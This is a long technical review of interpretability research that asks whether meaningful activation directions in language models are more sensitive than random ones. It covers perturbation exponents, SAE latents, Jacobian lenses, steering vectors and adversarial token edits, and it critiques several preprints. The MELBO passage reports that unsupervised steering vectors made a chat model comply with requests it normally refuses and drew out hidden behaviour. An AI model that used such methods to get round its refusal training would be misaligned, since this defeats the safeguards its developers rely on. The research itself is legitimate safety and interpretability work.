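Any linear approximation gives an exponent of p = 2, because the pushes that produce an output change of a given size lie on an ellipse, whatever the approximation's matrix J is. Measurements of gain therefore could not have found an exponent above 2. A higher exponent can appear only when the pushes are long enough to leave the linear range.

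An ellipse also cannot favour features over their mixtures in the way error correction would require. Suppose the squared response is 4 along one feature and 1 along another. At p = 2, their equal mixture has a squared response of 2.5, which is larger than the second feature's. If the features have equal responses, every mixture of them has that response too. With more features than dimensions, no ellipse can give all the features larger responses than their mixtures.

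These are the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The last column applies the formula above to each mean.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents (the 33 most active) | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| Sensitivity-optimised | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
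| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The sensitivity-optimised directions come from a search for perturbations with a large effect on later layers. They are the weakest of the positive results because their interval almost includes 2 and overlaps those of all three controls. The contrastive directions and the SAE latents are clearly separate from the controls.

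The comparison with random-difference directions matters most, because they are the closest match to the contrastive ones. It rules out the possibility that averaging activation differences is enough to raise p. The result for the controls is also what the theory predicts, since each random-difference direction is probably a blend of many features, and mixing two such blends gives another blend.

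Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then turned the directions in 40 of the contrastive pairs step by step towards random ones, and the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in all their variations of the experiment, which included other token positions and base texts from Chinese Wikipedia and computer code. It stayed in the same range in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Yi and Aya families. They present results only for contrastive directions in these five models, so they compare them with the theoretical value of 2 and not with controls from the same model.

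### The toy network

A small network with known features provides another test of the method, since nobody knows the true features of a language model. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs in which two features are on, out of a total that varied from 4,096 to 16,384. Pairs of true features gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, which were highest when the network had the most features per neuron. The exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true features, and was close to 2 for random directions.

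They conclude that the language models' exponent of about 2.3 is probably a lower bound, since contrastive directions only approximate the features that a model uses. This seems plausible if language models do correct errors feature by feature, but that is the very thing the experiment is meant to test. The toy network also passes its hidden values through the cube of a tanh function, which is almost flat near zero, so it suppresses small inputs by design. What the toy network does establish is that the method can detect feature-specific error correction where it exists. (The preprint itself places little weight on the toy network's exact values.)

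The toy network also shows that an exponent measured on pairs of concepts doesn't reliably predict how far those concepts outdo random directions. In the version with 8,192 features, pushes along two of the features broke the plateau at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, an equal mixture of them at 4.70, and isotropic random pushes at 5.93. One pair of features in this network had an exponent of 2.91. If we extend the formula from two features to all 8,192, which the preprint does not do, it predicts that a random push must be about 3.5 times as long as a push along one feature, but the measured factor is only 1.4.

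### What else could raise the exponent

The exponent doesn't show whether meaningful directions are more sensitive than random ones, because the fit divides each direction by its own plateau-breaking angle. Two directions that each need as long a push as a random one can still have an exponent above 2 if their mixture needs a longer push. SAE latents may be an example. In the forum post, they mostly had no more effect than the random controls, including at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, where the preprint reports an exponent of 2.28 for them. The two experiments chose their latents differently, so they are only loosely comparable, but their results don't contradict each other.

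The mixtures also have meaning. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma along the poverty end of the wealth direction and the female end of the gender direction together, it continued a neutral sentence with a story about a homeless woman. A person could easily name that mixture. The comparison is therefore between one concept at full strength and two concepts at 71% strength each. An exponent above 2 shows that the network treats some directions as special relative to their neighbours, but the test does not compare meaningful directions with noise.

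They offer two other explanations of their results. In both, the plateaus might reflect a general robustness that the model learned in training, so that small pushes have no effect within broad regions around real activations. The model might then have no error correction, or it might have error correction that is unrelated to the plateaus. They argue that the exponent would still show that the model treats the candidate directions specially, whatever causes the plateaus, and that seems right.

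The other possibility is that real activations lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers return slightly displaced activations to it. A push off the surface would then fade, while a push along it would survive. This account doesn't require a fixed list of feature directions, since which directions survive would depend on where the activation starts. It also fits Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that in GPT-2, real activations have plateaus around them while random points with the same mean and covariance do not. The exponents alone do not distinguish this account from error correction.

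Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions with high exponents in preliminary, unpublished experiments. The search found directions that did not otherwise behave like features, and they now regard an exponent p above 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient. The high exponents of the contrastive directions are therefore consistent with their being features, but do not establish it.

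### Activations assembled from SAE latents

The preprint *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* concludes that an activation from real text is more than a list of the features in it. The experimenters pushed GPT-2 small's activations after the first layer, at the last token, towards four kinds of target. The first was the activation of another text, and the second was a covariance-matched artificial activation. They made the other two by replacing each SAE latent active in the original text with a different latent. In the simple version, each replacement was about as common in text as the original latent. The structured version also kept the cosine between each latent and the strongest one. They made 1,000 pushes towards each kind of target and recorded where the final layer's response was steepest.

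| Target of the push | Mean length at the steepest point |
|---|---|
| Activation of another text | 20.6 |
| Replaced latents, structured version | 21.7 |
| Replaced latents, simple version | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched artificial activation | 26.2 |

A simple collection of latents, without the right relations among them, was closer to the artificial activation than to a real one, which counts against the idea that meaningful latents are enough. The structured version came much closer to real text, but part of its lead over the simple version arose because the simple targets were further away. The gap shrank when the experimenters scaled each perturbation to the distance of its target.

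All four pushes subtract the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that without this subtraction, real activations had hardly any advantage over artificial ones, so these results probably reflect the effect of arriving at a plausible activation more than the effect of the direction of travel. The distances fit this interpretation. Real targets were about 40 away on average, so the response was steepest roughly halfway there, where we would expect a boundary between two plateaus.

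In another test, the experimenters started from real, structured artificial and simple artificial activations and pushed each towards an artificial one. Real activations had the most pronounced plateaus, followed by the structured artificial ones and then the simple ones. The structured artificial activations therefore lacked some of the robustness of real ones.

### How much of a random push reaches the output

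Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) study steering vectors, here contrastive directions that an experimenter adds to change a model's behaviour, in the preprint *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They argue that the Jacobian from a layer to the logits has a large null space, meaning a set of directions with zero gain. They estimate that it takes up 94% of the space in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% to 88% in Qwen2.5-3B. An isotropic random push would have the same share of its squared length in the null space. If they are right, most of a random push has no effect on the output, which alone would explain why random directions are a weak control.

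The mathematical part is sound, since adding a vector with zero gain to a steering vector can't change the linear prediction. But Venkatesh and Kurapath based their estimate on activations rather than the Jacobian. They collected activations from 200 prompts, computed the covariance matrix, and counted how many of its singular values exceeded 0.01. This measures where activations vary rather than what the output responds to, and a direction along which activations never vary can still have a large gain. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the null space of the covariance matrix coincides with that of the Jacobian.

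The method could hardly have produced a different result. If each prompt supplies one activation, as in the other experiments, the covariance matrix of 200 activations has at most 199 non-zero singular values. At least 95% of Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would then count as null, even if every direction affected the output.

The percentages also don't match their stated definition, the number of dimensions minus the rank, divided by the number of dimensions. A quarter of the way through Llama, the rank was 57, so the percentage should be 98.6%, but the preprint reports 94.3%. The formula gives 94.3% if the number of dimensions is entered as 1,000 instead of 4,096. All six reported values fit the same mistake.

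Their main behavioural test added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector and scored the text for traits such as formality and sentiment. The scores hardly changed, differing on average by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. This shows that a random addition has little effect on the scored traits, but the text could still differ in other respects. They gave the added vectors length 1 but do not describe rescaling the steering vector, which was an average difference, so the additions may have been comparatively short.

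A further test in the same preprint measures how much the logits move when random vectors, perpendicular to the steering vector and equally long, are added. They moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, which contradicts the idea that such pushes are invisible. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio, the effect of adding the perpendicular vector divided by the effect of replacing the steering vector with a random one, which ranges from 0.47 to 0.73. However, replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a displacement 1.41 times as long as either vector. If all directions had the same gain, the ratio would be 1/1.41, or 0.71, even with no null space. The five values for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

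The same measurements provide a comparison of contrastive and isotropic random directions at the middle layer, which the preprint does not draw out. Dividing the steering vector's effect on the logits by that of the equally long perpendicular vector gives:

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| Truthfulness | 1.70 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| Agreeableness | 1.41 | 1.17 |
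| Politeness | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The contrastive directions had 18% to 85% more effect than random ones in Llama, but almost no more effect than even the weakest control in Qwen. These ratios are rough, because the random push started from an activation that the steering vector had already moved, and because distances between logits include changes that don't affect the probabilities. Still, they suggest that the advantage of meaningful directions over isotropic ones varies considerably between models, and that curves from early layers of Gemma are a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

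## Whether the most sensitive directions carry meaning

Most of the experiments so far started from a concept, but researchers can also start from the directions with the largest effect. The definition of a singular direction doesn't refer to language, so it would be a discovery if the first few singular directions generally represented things like topic or tense.

### Searching for the push with the largest effect

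Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, search by optimisation. Their method, MELBO, adds one vector v at an early layer, at every token position, and adjusts v step by step to move the activations at a later layer as far as possible. In its simplest form it solves

maximise Σₜ ||hₜ(v) − hₜ(0)||², subject to ||v|| = R,

where hₜ(v) is the later activation at position t. The search needs no list of concepts and can run on a single prompt.

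The solution depends on the length R. If R is tiny, the displacement is close to Jv, so the search returns the singular direction with the highest gain. MELBO uses pushes long enough to change what the model writes, and at that length the search can return a direction with a modest gain if it leaves the activation plateau early. In the earlier invented example, the search would return direction A at a length of 2 and direction B at a length of 6.

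Mack and Turner then steered models with the vectors they found. Some made a chat model comply with requests it normally refuses, and others made a model reason step by step or brought out behaviour that its trainers had hidden. The search used no information about these behaviours. This is good evidence that some directions with unusually large effects correspond to something people can name.

Examples of meaningful steering vectors are much weaker evidence about what share of the most sensitive directions carry meaning than about whether any do. Searches from different random starting points lead to different vectors, and somebody then reads the steered text and writes up the striking cases. If 64 searches returned 64 vectors and a reader could label a quarter of them, the 16 labelled vectors would provide plenty of examples for an article, even though three-quarters of the directions had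 no label.

The experimenter also introduces selection by choosing R, the vector's length, so that the text is different but still fluent. Fluent text is nearly always about something, so it is easy to label. A fairer test would label each vector using one set of prompts, then ask a second reader to match the labels to steered text from new prompts. The same readers should also label random vectors, lengthened until they change the output probabilities as much as the vectors found by the search. If the random vectors are just as easy to label, the labels reflect the model's fluency rather than the search.

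Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that directions optimised for sensitivity had exponents closer to those of the random controls than contrastive directions did, which is another reason to be cautious about assuming that the most sensitive directions carry meaning.

### Reading singular directions as tokens

Singular directions come in pairs. For each input direction v there is an output direction u, and a short push along v moves the output along u:

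Jv = σu,

where σ is the gain. If the output is the final hidden state, a researcher can multiply u by the matrix that produces the logits and list the tokens whose logits rise most. If the push is to an input embedding, the researcher can list the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to v.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, read both kinds of direction in this way, but from a modified Jacobian. He wanted a matrix that reproduces the model's whole output for a prompt, whereas an ordinary Jacobian only approximates changes to it. He used the fact that each nonlinear part of these models multiplies something linear by a factor that depends on the input, such as one over the vector's length in RMSNorm or the weights in attention. Golden froze these factors at their values for the given prompt. What remains is linear, so the output is exactly a sum of one matrix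 times one embedding for each input token:

y = J⁺₁x₁ + J⁺₂x₂ + … + J⁺ₖxₖ.

In float32, the sum matched the real output to about one part in a million. Golden calls the matrices the "detached" Jacobian and computed them for models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The detached Jacobian does not measure sensitivity, because it holds fixed some factors that would change if the input actually changed. For example, some models use the function x × sigmoid(x) in their MLPs. Treating the sigmoid as a constant gives the first slope below, and ordinary differentiation gives the second.

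| x | Slope with the sigmoid frozen | Ordinary derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

At −2 the frozen slope has the wrong sign, since a small increase in x lowers the output. The difference is starker for RMSNorm, where a push along x itself has a true gain of zero but, with the length frozen, has the same gain as any other direction. Freezing the attention weights also leaves out every case in which a push makes the model attend to different words. Golden says that the matrices hold only at the exact input and would be extremely different a short distance away. The leading directions of J⁺ are therefore those the model builds its prediction from, and they need not be the ones along which it is most easily disturbed.

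His main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Llama 3.2 3B continues it with "most", and the leading output directions decode to tokens such as "most" and "one". Across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models he compared, many output directions decode to words about bridges and the local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge.

Some of this follows from the construction. Golden found that the singular values fall very steeply. If a single token's matrix supplies most of the output and a single singular value dominates it, then

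y ≈ σ₁(v₁·x)u₁,

so u₁ has to lie along y, and y is the vector that decodes to the predicted token. Finding "most" in the leading output direction then largely repeats the prediction. The geographical words are more informative, because the model didn't go on to write most of them.

A readable output direction is also poor evidence about the input direction paired with it. Suppose J has only one non-zero singular value. Any push r then moves the output by

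Jr = σ(v·r)u.

A random push moves the output along the same readable direction u, but typically only 1/64 as far in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The output direction u would decode to "bridge" even if the input direction v were indistinguishable from noise. A perturbation experiment pushes along v, so the question is whether v carries meaning.

Some of the input directions Golden decoded matched words in the prompt, such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", while others had no clear relation to it. With a vocabulary this large, the prompt words are unlikely to have appeared by chance, though the construction may again contribute, since the matrix for "bridge" has to turn that token's embedding into part of the output. When he decoded the outputs of individual layers, those from early layers were unintelligible, and recognisable words appeared fairly abruptly in later ones.

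In a pilot experiment, he also used a detached Jacobian for steering. He computed it at a later layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of other prompts, and mixed the result into their activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment used the whole matrix, so it doesn't show what the leading input direction would do alone.

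### The Jacobian lens

A method that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, the Jacobian lens, uses the ordinary derivative. It takes the Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last layer and averages it over many prompts and token positions, including the effect of a push at one position on later ones. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by this average matrix J̄ and converts the result into token probabilities. The average also gives each token q its own direction at the intermediate layer,

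j_q = J̄'w_q,

where w_q is the token's row in the matrix that produces the logits. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a small push along j_q raises that token's logit faster, on average, than an equal push in any other direction.

These directions have names because the researcher starts from a token, so their names are not a finding about the most sensitive directions. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give the exact relation between the two:

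j_q = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ·w_q)vᵢ.

Each token's direction is a mixture of singular input directions, with more weight on those with a high gain. Suppose there are two singular input directions, v₁ and v₂, with gains 4 and 1, and two tokens with w_q = (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), written in terms of u₁ and u₂. The tokens are perpendicular at the output, but their directions at the intermediate layer are (2.4, 0.8) and (3.2, −0.6) in terms of v₁ and v₂. These have a cosine of 0.87 with each other, and cosines of 0.95 and 0.98 with v₁. The most sensitive direction, v₁, is therefore close to both tokens' directions and doesn't represent either token in particular.

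Averaging also changes which directions count as sensitive. Ostrow and colleagues show that the gain of J̄ along v is a product of three factors: the average size of the response, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. For the last factor, consider three directions and the responses to them in two contexts:

| Direction | Response in context 1 | Response in context 2 | Average length | Gain in the averaged Jacobian |
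|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| B | (10, 0) | (−10, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| C | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 10 | 7.1 |

B has more than three times the gain of A in both contexts, but its effect vanishes from the average. The lens favours directions that have the same effect in every context, and these are probably easier to name than directions whose effect depends on the prompt. The lens may therefore make the most sensitive directions of a single prompt seem more readable than they are. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the average Jacobian, taken from halfway through the model, differed considerably from those of the individual Jacobians.

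They also tested the lens where the right answer was known. They trained two-layer transformers to predict symbols generated by three hidden variables, and varied how long each variable kept its value. The leading singular directions of the averaged Jacobian matched the model's internal estimates of the three variables, in the order the theory predicted. When the variables instead rotated at different speeds, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. This is the clearest case of highly sensitive directions turning out to be meaningful. But in a world with three variables, the output has little else to depend on. (In a third, noisier test, some leading directions instead tracked whether the current symbol revealed the variables at all.)

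Directions with low gain may also carry meaning. Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, split the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B into 1,536 "live" directions, which have the highest gain in the averaged Jacobian, and 768 "quiet" ones. Removing the quiet part of the activations improved results on SAEBench, a set of tests for how well representations separate concepts. That favours the live directions, but they make up two-thirds of the space, so they aren't a small, highly sensitive group. Noroozi and colleagues caution that the quiet directions may still carry semantic information or be relevant in some contexts. Direction B above, which would count as quiet, shows how this can happen.

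### Contrasting changes of meaning with paraphrases

Two papers published in 2026 use meaning in the search for sensitive directions. Both start from an anchor sentence, a set of paraphrases and a set of variants with a different meaning. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?" and a variant with a different meaning is a question about the national currency.

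Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, measure how far the variants move the activation. Let Δ be a variant's activation minus the anchor's. Its squared movement along a direction v is (v'Δ)² = v'ΔΔ'v. Let P be the average of ΔΔ' over the paraphrases and M the average over the meaning-changing variants. The method looks for directions with a large quotient

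λ(v) = v'Mv / v'(P + εI)v,

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. Without ε, the denominator would be zero in most directions, because ten paraphrases can only move the activation within ten dimensions.

Lengthening v doesn't change the quotient, so we can hold the denominator at 1 and maximise v'Mv. At the maximum, the gradient of v'Mv has to be a multiple of the gradient of the denominator, which gives

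Mv = λ(P + εI)v.

This is a generalised eigenproblem. Multiplying both sides by v' shows that λ equals the quotient, so the solution with the largest λ is the best direction, and the others rank by their λ.

*Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) keeps the quotient but replaces the movements with Fisher matrices. M becomes the average Fisher matrix at the meaning-changing variants, and P becomes the average at the paraphrases. A direction now scores highly if a small push along it changes the model's predictions more for the meaning-changing variants than for the paraphrases.

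Consider a case with two dimensions, where M has 100 and 9 on its diagonal, P has 100 and 1, and ε is small enough to ignore:

| Direction | v'Mv | v'Pv | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 54.5 | 50.5 | 1.08 |
| (0, 1) | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The method selects (0, 1), even though a push along (1, 0) changes the predictions in the meaning-changing texts eleven times as much. It discards the most sensitive direction because that direction is equally sensitive in both sets of texts. Success therefore shows that some directions are both meaningful and influential. It is not evidence about the most sensitive directions overall, because the method selects for meaning and may have rejected them.

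The two versions also concern different parts of the network. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that if small, isotropic changes at the input produced the movements, the leading directions of M would be the output directions u of the Jacobian from the input to that layer. The covariance method thus finds the directions in which activations move when the text changes. Only the Fisher method measures how sensitive the model's output is to a change at that layer.

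The Fisher quotient compares sensitivity at one set of texts with sensitivity at another, without using the displacement from the anchor to a variant. A direction could therefore score well because the model's next-word predictions are less certain after the altered sentences, even if moving along the direction doesn't alter meaning.

### What the contrastive methods found

Dasgupta and colleagues built 1,400 groups, each with one anchor, 20 paraphrases and 20 meaning-changing variants, and studied nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the directions for each group from half of its variants and tested them on the other half. At the four layers with the strongest contrast, they took the last token's activation and swapped only the part within the selected subspace for the corresponding part from another sentence. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities,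 using KL divergence. For comparison, they replaced everything outside the subspace.

Tanvir and Zhong ran a similar test on seven models at layer 10. They selected 16 directions and changed the activations at every token. Their full dataset has 1,800 anchors, each with 10 paraphrases and 64 meaning-changing variants, but this test covers only three anchors.

| What the experimenters replaced | Paraphrase as donor | Meaning-changing donor |
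|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and colleagues: the selected subspace | 0.034 to 0.052 | 0.337 to 0.427 |
| Dasgupta and colleagues: everything else | 0.118 to 0.149 | 0.109 to 0.138 |
| Tanvir and Zhong: the selected subspace, mean | 0.003 | 3.790 |
| Tanvir and Zhong: everything else, mean | 0.114 | 2.040 |

In the first pair of rows, the selected subspace responds 8 to 10 times as strongly to a change of meaning as to a paraphrase, while the rest of the activation responds about equally to both. But neither paper reports matching the lengths of the replacements. The covariance method picks directions along which changes of meaning move the activation a lot and paraphrases hardly move it, so change-of-meaning replacements in the selected subspace are longer by design. For small changes to the activation, KL divergence grows with the square of their length, so a replacement three times as long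 would have nine times the effect even if all directions had the same gain.

Another problem with the second pair of rows is that 14 of the 21 divergences behind the mean of 3.790 lie less than 0.05 above a whole number, for example 3.002, 2.001 and 4.022. Chance alone would put about one of 21 values in that range, and only one of the 21 behind the mean of 2.040 falls there. Tanvir and Zhong don't comment on the pattern. Somebody should reproduce the experiment before anyone relies on these figures.

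Their broader comparison of the two methods covers five depths in each of the seven models. For each method, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the effect of a meaning-changing replacement to that of a paraphrase. The Fisher subspace had the higher value at every depth. Its average advantage ranged from 0.170 in Gemma to 0.368 in Qwen2.5, which means the ratio was about 19% to 44% higher. The depth with the largest advantage varied between models.

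They also compared paraphrases with altered sentences that moved the activation equally far, to within 10%. The altered sentence changed the predictions at least twice as much as the paraphrase in 5.8% of these pairs in LLaMA-3 and up to 24.1% in Mistral. This confirms that distance alone doesn't determine the effect. But they don't report how often the paraphrase had at least twice the effect, so the result doesn't show that changes of meaning generally do more at equal distance.

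A retrieval test shows how widely meaning is spread through an activation. Tanvir and Zhong projected activations onto 16 directions and checked whether a held-out paraphrase was closer to the anchor than five altered sentences were. Guessing would succeed one time in six. These are averages over the seven models:

| Activations used | Paraphrase ranked first |
|---|---|
| All dimensions | 87.3% |
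| 16 Fisher-selected directions | 88.5% |
| 16 leading principal components | 82.9% |
| 16 random directions | 80.3% |
| 16 covariance-selected directions | 79.1% |

The Fisher directions rank first by a small margin, but the most striking result is for random directions. A random subspace keeps most of the information needed for this task, even though almost all of it lies along low-gain directions if the gain falls as steeply as it did on the Llama prompt that Islam and colleagues studied. Being able to read meaning from a set of directions is therefore a weak test of whether they are special, and any claim that sensitive directions are meaningful needs a comparison with a random subspace of the same size.

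The number of sentences limits both methods. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated each subspace from ten meaning-changing variants, which allows at most ten non-zero eigenvalues. They also report results for 32 directions, and the data gave no reason to choose at least 22 of those. (The results for 1, 10 and 32 directions nearly coincide, so the first direction probably does most of the work.)

For the Fisher method, Tanvir and Zhong kept only the most likely next tokens for each variant, and in their stability tests they kept 8. With 8 tokens, ten paraphrases cover at most 80 dimensions, while 64 altered sentences cover up to 512. Hundreds of directions can therefore have no recorded sensitivity to paraphrases only because there were so few paraphrases, and these directions get the highest quotients. Testing on held-out sentences reduces this problem, because a direction that looked insensitive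 by chance should score lower on new paraphrases.

Both datasets consist of constructed sentences, and Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multilingual or naturally occurring texts might behave differently. They also concede that the part they call "nuisance" retains some meaning.

Tanvir and Zhong compared their subspace with random directions, principal components and two covariance methods, but not with the most sensitive directions, which are the leading directions of the Fisher matrix itself, without any contrast. Running the same retrieval test on these directions, together with replacements of equal length, would be a simple, direct way to test whether they carry meaning.

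### Measuring the overlap of two subspaces

Such an experiment also needs a measure of how much the sensitive directions overlap with the meaningful ones. It is better to compare the spaces the two sets span than to compare directions one at a time, because directions with nearly equal gains can swap places or blend when the data change slightly.

Let A be a matrix whose k columns are the most sensitive directions, and B one whose k columns span the meaningful subspace, for example a set of contrastive directions. The columns of each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Define

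overlap = (sum of the squared entries of A'B) / k.

The overlap between the sensitive and meaningful subspaces is the mean squared cosine of the angles between them. It equals the share of the sensitive subspace that lies within the meaningful one, so it is 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

For random subspaces of n dimensions, each entry of A'B is the cosine between two random directions, so its square averages 1/n. There are k² entries, which gives

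expected overlap = (k² × 1/n) / k = k/n.

With 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap expected by chance is 0.39%, and random pairs of subspaces rarely differ from that by more than 0.1 percentage points. An overlap of 5%, about 13 times chance, would be overwhelming evidence of a connection, even though 95% of the sensitive subspace would lie outside the meaningful one. A report should therefore give both the overlap and its ratio to chance.

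Isotropic chance is too easy a standard here, as it was for single directions. If both subspaces lie within a 500-dimensional part of the space where activations vary, they would overlap by 3.2% without having anything else in common. The control should draw random subspaces that follow the covariance of real activations. (Like relative gain, the overlap also depends on the coordinates of the activations.)

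Tanvir and Zhong report a distance d between their Fisher and covariance subspaces, which corresponds to an overlap of 1 − d². The overlap ranges from about 0.4% to 1.4% across the seven models, compared with 0.4% to 0.8% expected by chance for 16 directions in models of these widths. Two estimates of the Fisher subspace from different sentences overlapped by 78% to 85%, so noise isn't the main reason for the low overlap between the Fisher and covariance subspaces. The directions in which a change of meaning moves the activation most, relative to paraphrases, are therefore almost unrelated to those that matter most to the model's predictions by the same contrast.

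That result matters because both methods were meant to find meaningful directions. If two reasonable definitions of a "meaningful subspace" produce subspaces that overlap at close to chance, a low overlap between either one and the most sensitive directions would be hard to interpret. The experimenter would need to fix the definition in advance and preferably try more than one.

### Whether prompts and layers share sensitive directions

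Naming a direction is useful only if it keeps the same role across prompts, and the leading directions can change with the prompt. Golden had to compute new matrices for every sequence, and even the first token's matrix changed as Llama 3.2 3B added words to its own text. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated a separate subspace for every anchor and claim only that the same kind of structure recurs, not that one subspace works for all texts. The 78% to 85% agreement in Tanvir and Zhong's work is also between estimates for the same anchor. None of these studies measured how far the most sensitive directions of unrelated prompts coincide, although the overlap measure above would make that easy.

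The averaged Jacobian also can't show whether prompts share sensitive directions, because it has leading directions whether or not they do. To test this, a researcher could find the leading directions on one half of the prompts and compare their gain on each prompt in the other half with that prompt's own highest gain. If a prompt's highest gain is 10, a gain of 8 along one of these directions indicates that the prompts have much in common, while a gain of 2 indicates that they have little.

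The same issue arises between layers, where high gain in individual layers produces a single dominant direction only if the layers are aligned. Suppose each of two successive layers stretches one direction by 3 and leaves all the others unchanged. If the first layer's stretched output lies along the direction that the second layer stretches, the combined gain is 9. If the two are perpendicular, the highest combined gain is 3, and two different input directions reach it.

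Golden found that the leading directions in Llama 3.2 3B change with depth. He compared the top two singular vectors of the detached Jacobian up to each layer with those for the complete model. They had almost no similarity for the first ten of the 28 layers and began to converge from layer 11. Much of the evidence about meaningful directions comes from pushes at early layers, whereas the readable singular directions mostly come from later ones. A direction that decodes to "bridge" at layer 20 therefore doesn't show what makes the model sensitive at layer 2, let alone at the input embeddings.

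## Whether rewording a prompt does more harm than random changes

Users change prompts by typing, so most care about how a model reacts to a reworded question or a misspelt word, not to a vector an experimenter adds. But meaningful and random changes are harder to compare fairly in text than inside the network.

Rewording is hard to compare fairly with random changes, partly because text can't change by an arbitrarily small amount. For that reason, *Adversarial Training Methods* (2016) made small changes to word embeddings instead. The size of text edits also varies in uncontrolled ways. Replacing "big" with "large" probably moves the embedding less than replacing it with "Thursday", so if "large" does less harm, the reason could be that it preserves the meaning or just that the change is smaller. An edit may also change the task, and then a different answer may be correct.

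### Pushes towards real words

Sato and colleagues made an early attempt to give embedding pushes a readable meaning, in work on adversarial training, where a model learns from inputs altered to raise its error. The usual alteration follows the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, wherever that points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, built the push from directions to other words instead. If w is a word's embedding and wₖ the embedding of an alternative, then

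dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ||wₖ − w||, and the push is Σ αₖdₖ.

They used a linear approximation to choose the weights α that would raise the error most for a given overall size. A large positive weight on "terrible" suggests that putting "terrible" in that position would raise the error a lot. In practice, they used only the ten nearest words.

They tested this on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. One classified the sentiment of a text, and another, which read in both directions, detected grammatical errors. Training with the restricted pushes maintained or improved performance. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, projected each push onto the direction to a nearby word and dropped the smallest pushes so that only a few words in a sentence changed.

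This is useful as a training method, but it doesn't show that word directions are especially sensitive. The search picks the most harmful combination of ten directions. Even if those directions were random and perpendicular, the best combination would typically have √10, or about 3.2, times the effect of a single random push of the same length. The right control would be the same search over ten random directions.

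The sizes don't match either, because the limit applies to the weights and not to the push. Suppose the original word and its ten neighbours are all equally far apart, so that the directions from the word to its neighbours meet at 60°. With equal weights, the push is 2.3 times as long as the weights' limit. It also points to a blend of ten words, which nobody could type as a replacement.

### Tokens chosen to do damage

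Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared harmful and random edits in actual text. They took 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and replaced up to 5% or 30% of the tokens in each. Their attack, based on an earlier method called HotFlip, chooses positions at random. At each one, it uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the model's error, and shortlists the top 50. It then tries all 50 and keeps the one that raises the error most, if any do. For every replacement the attack made, the control put a random token in the same position.

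The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the logarithm of the perplexity.

| Model | 5%, attack | 5%, random | 30%, attack | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
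| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The attack did more damage than random tokens in all twelve comparisons. It also changed the models' generated text more, though the gap was small at 30% (0.61 to 0.64 for the attack and 0.57 to 0.58 for random tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1). Measured from GPT-2's NLL of 3.92 on clean text, the attack raised NLL about 1.6 times as much as random tokens did at both rates.

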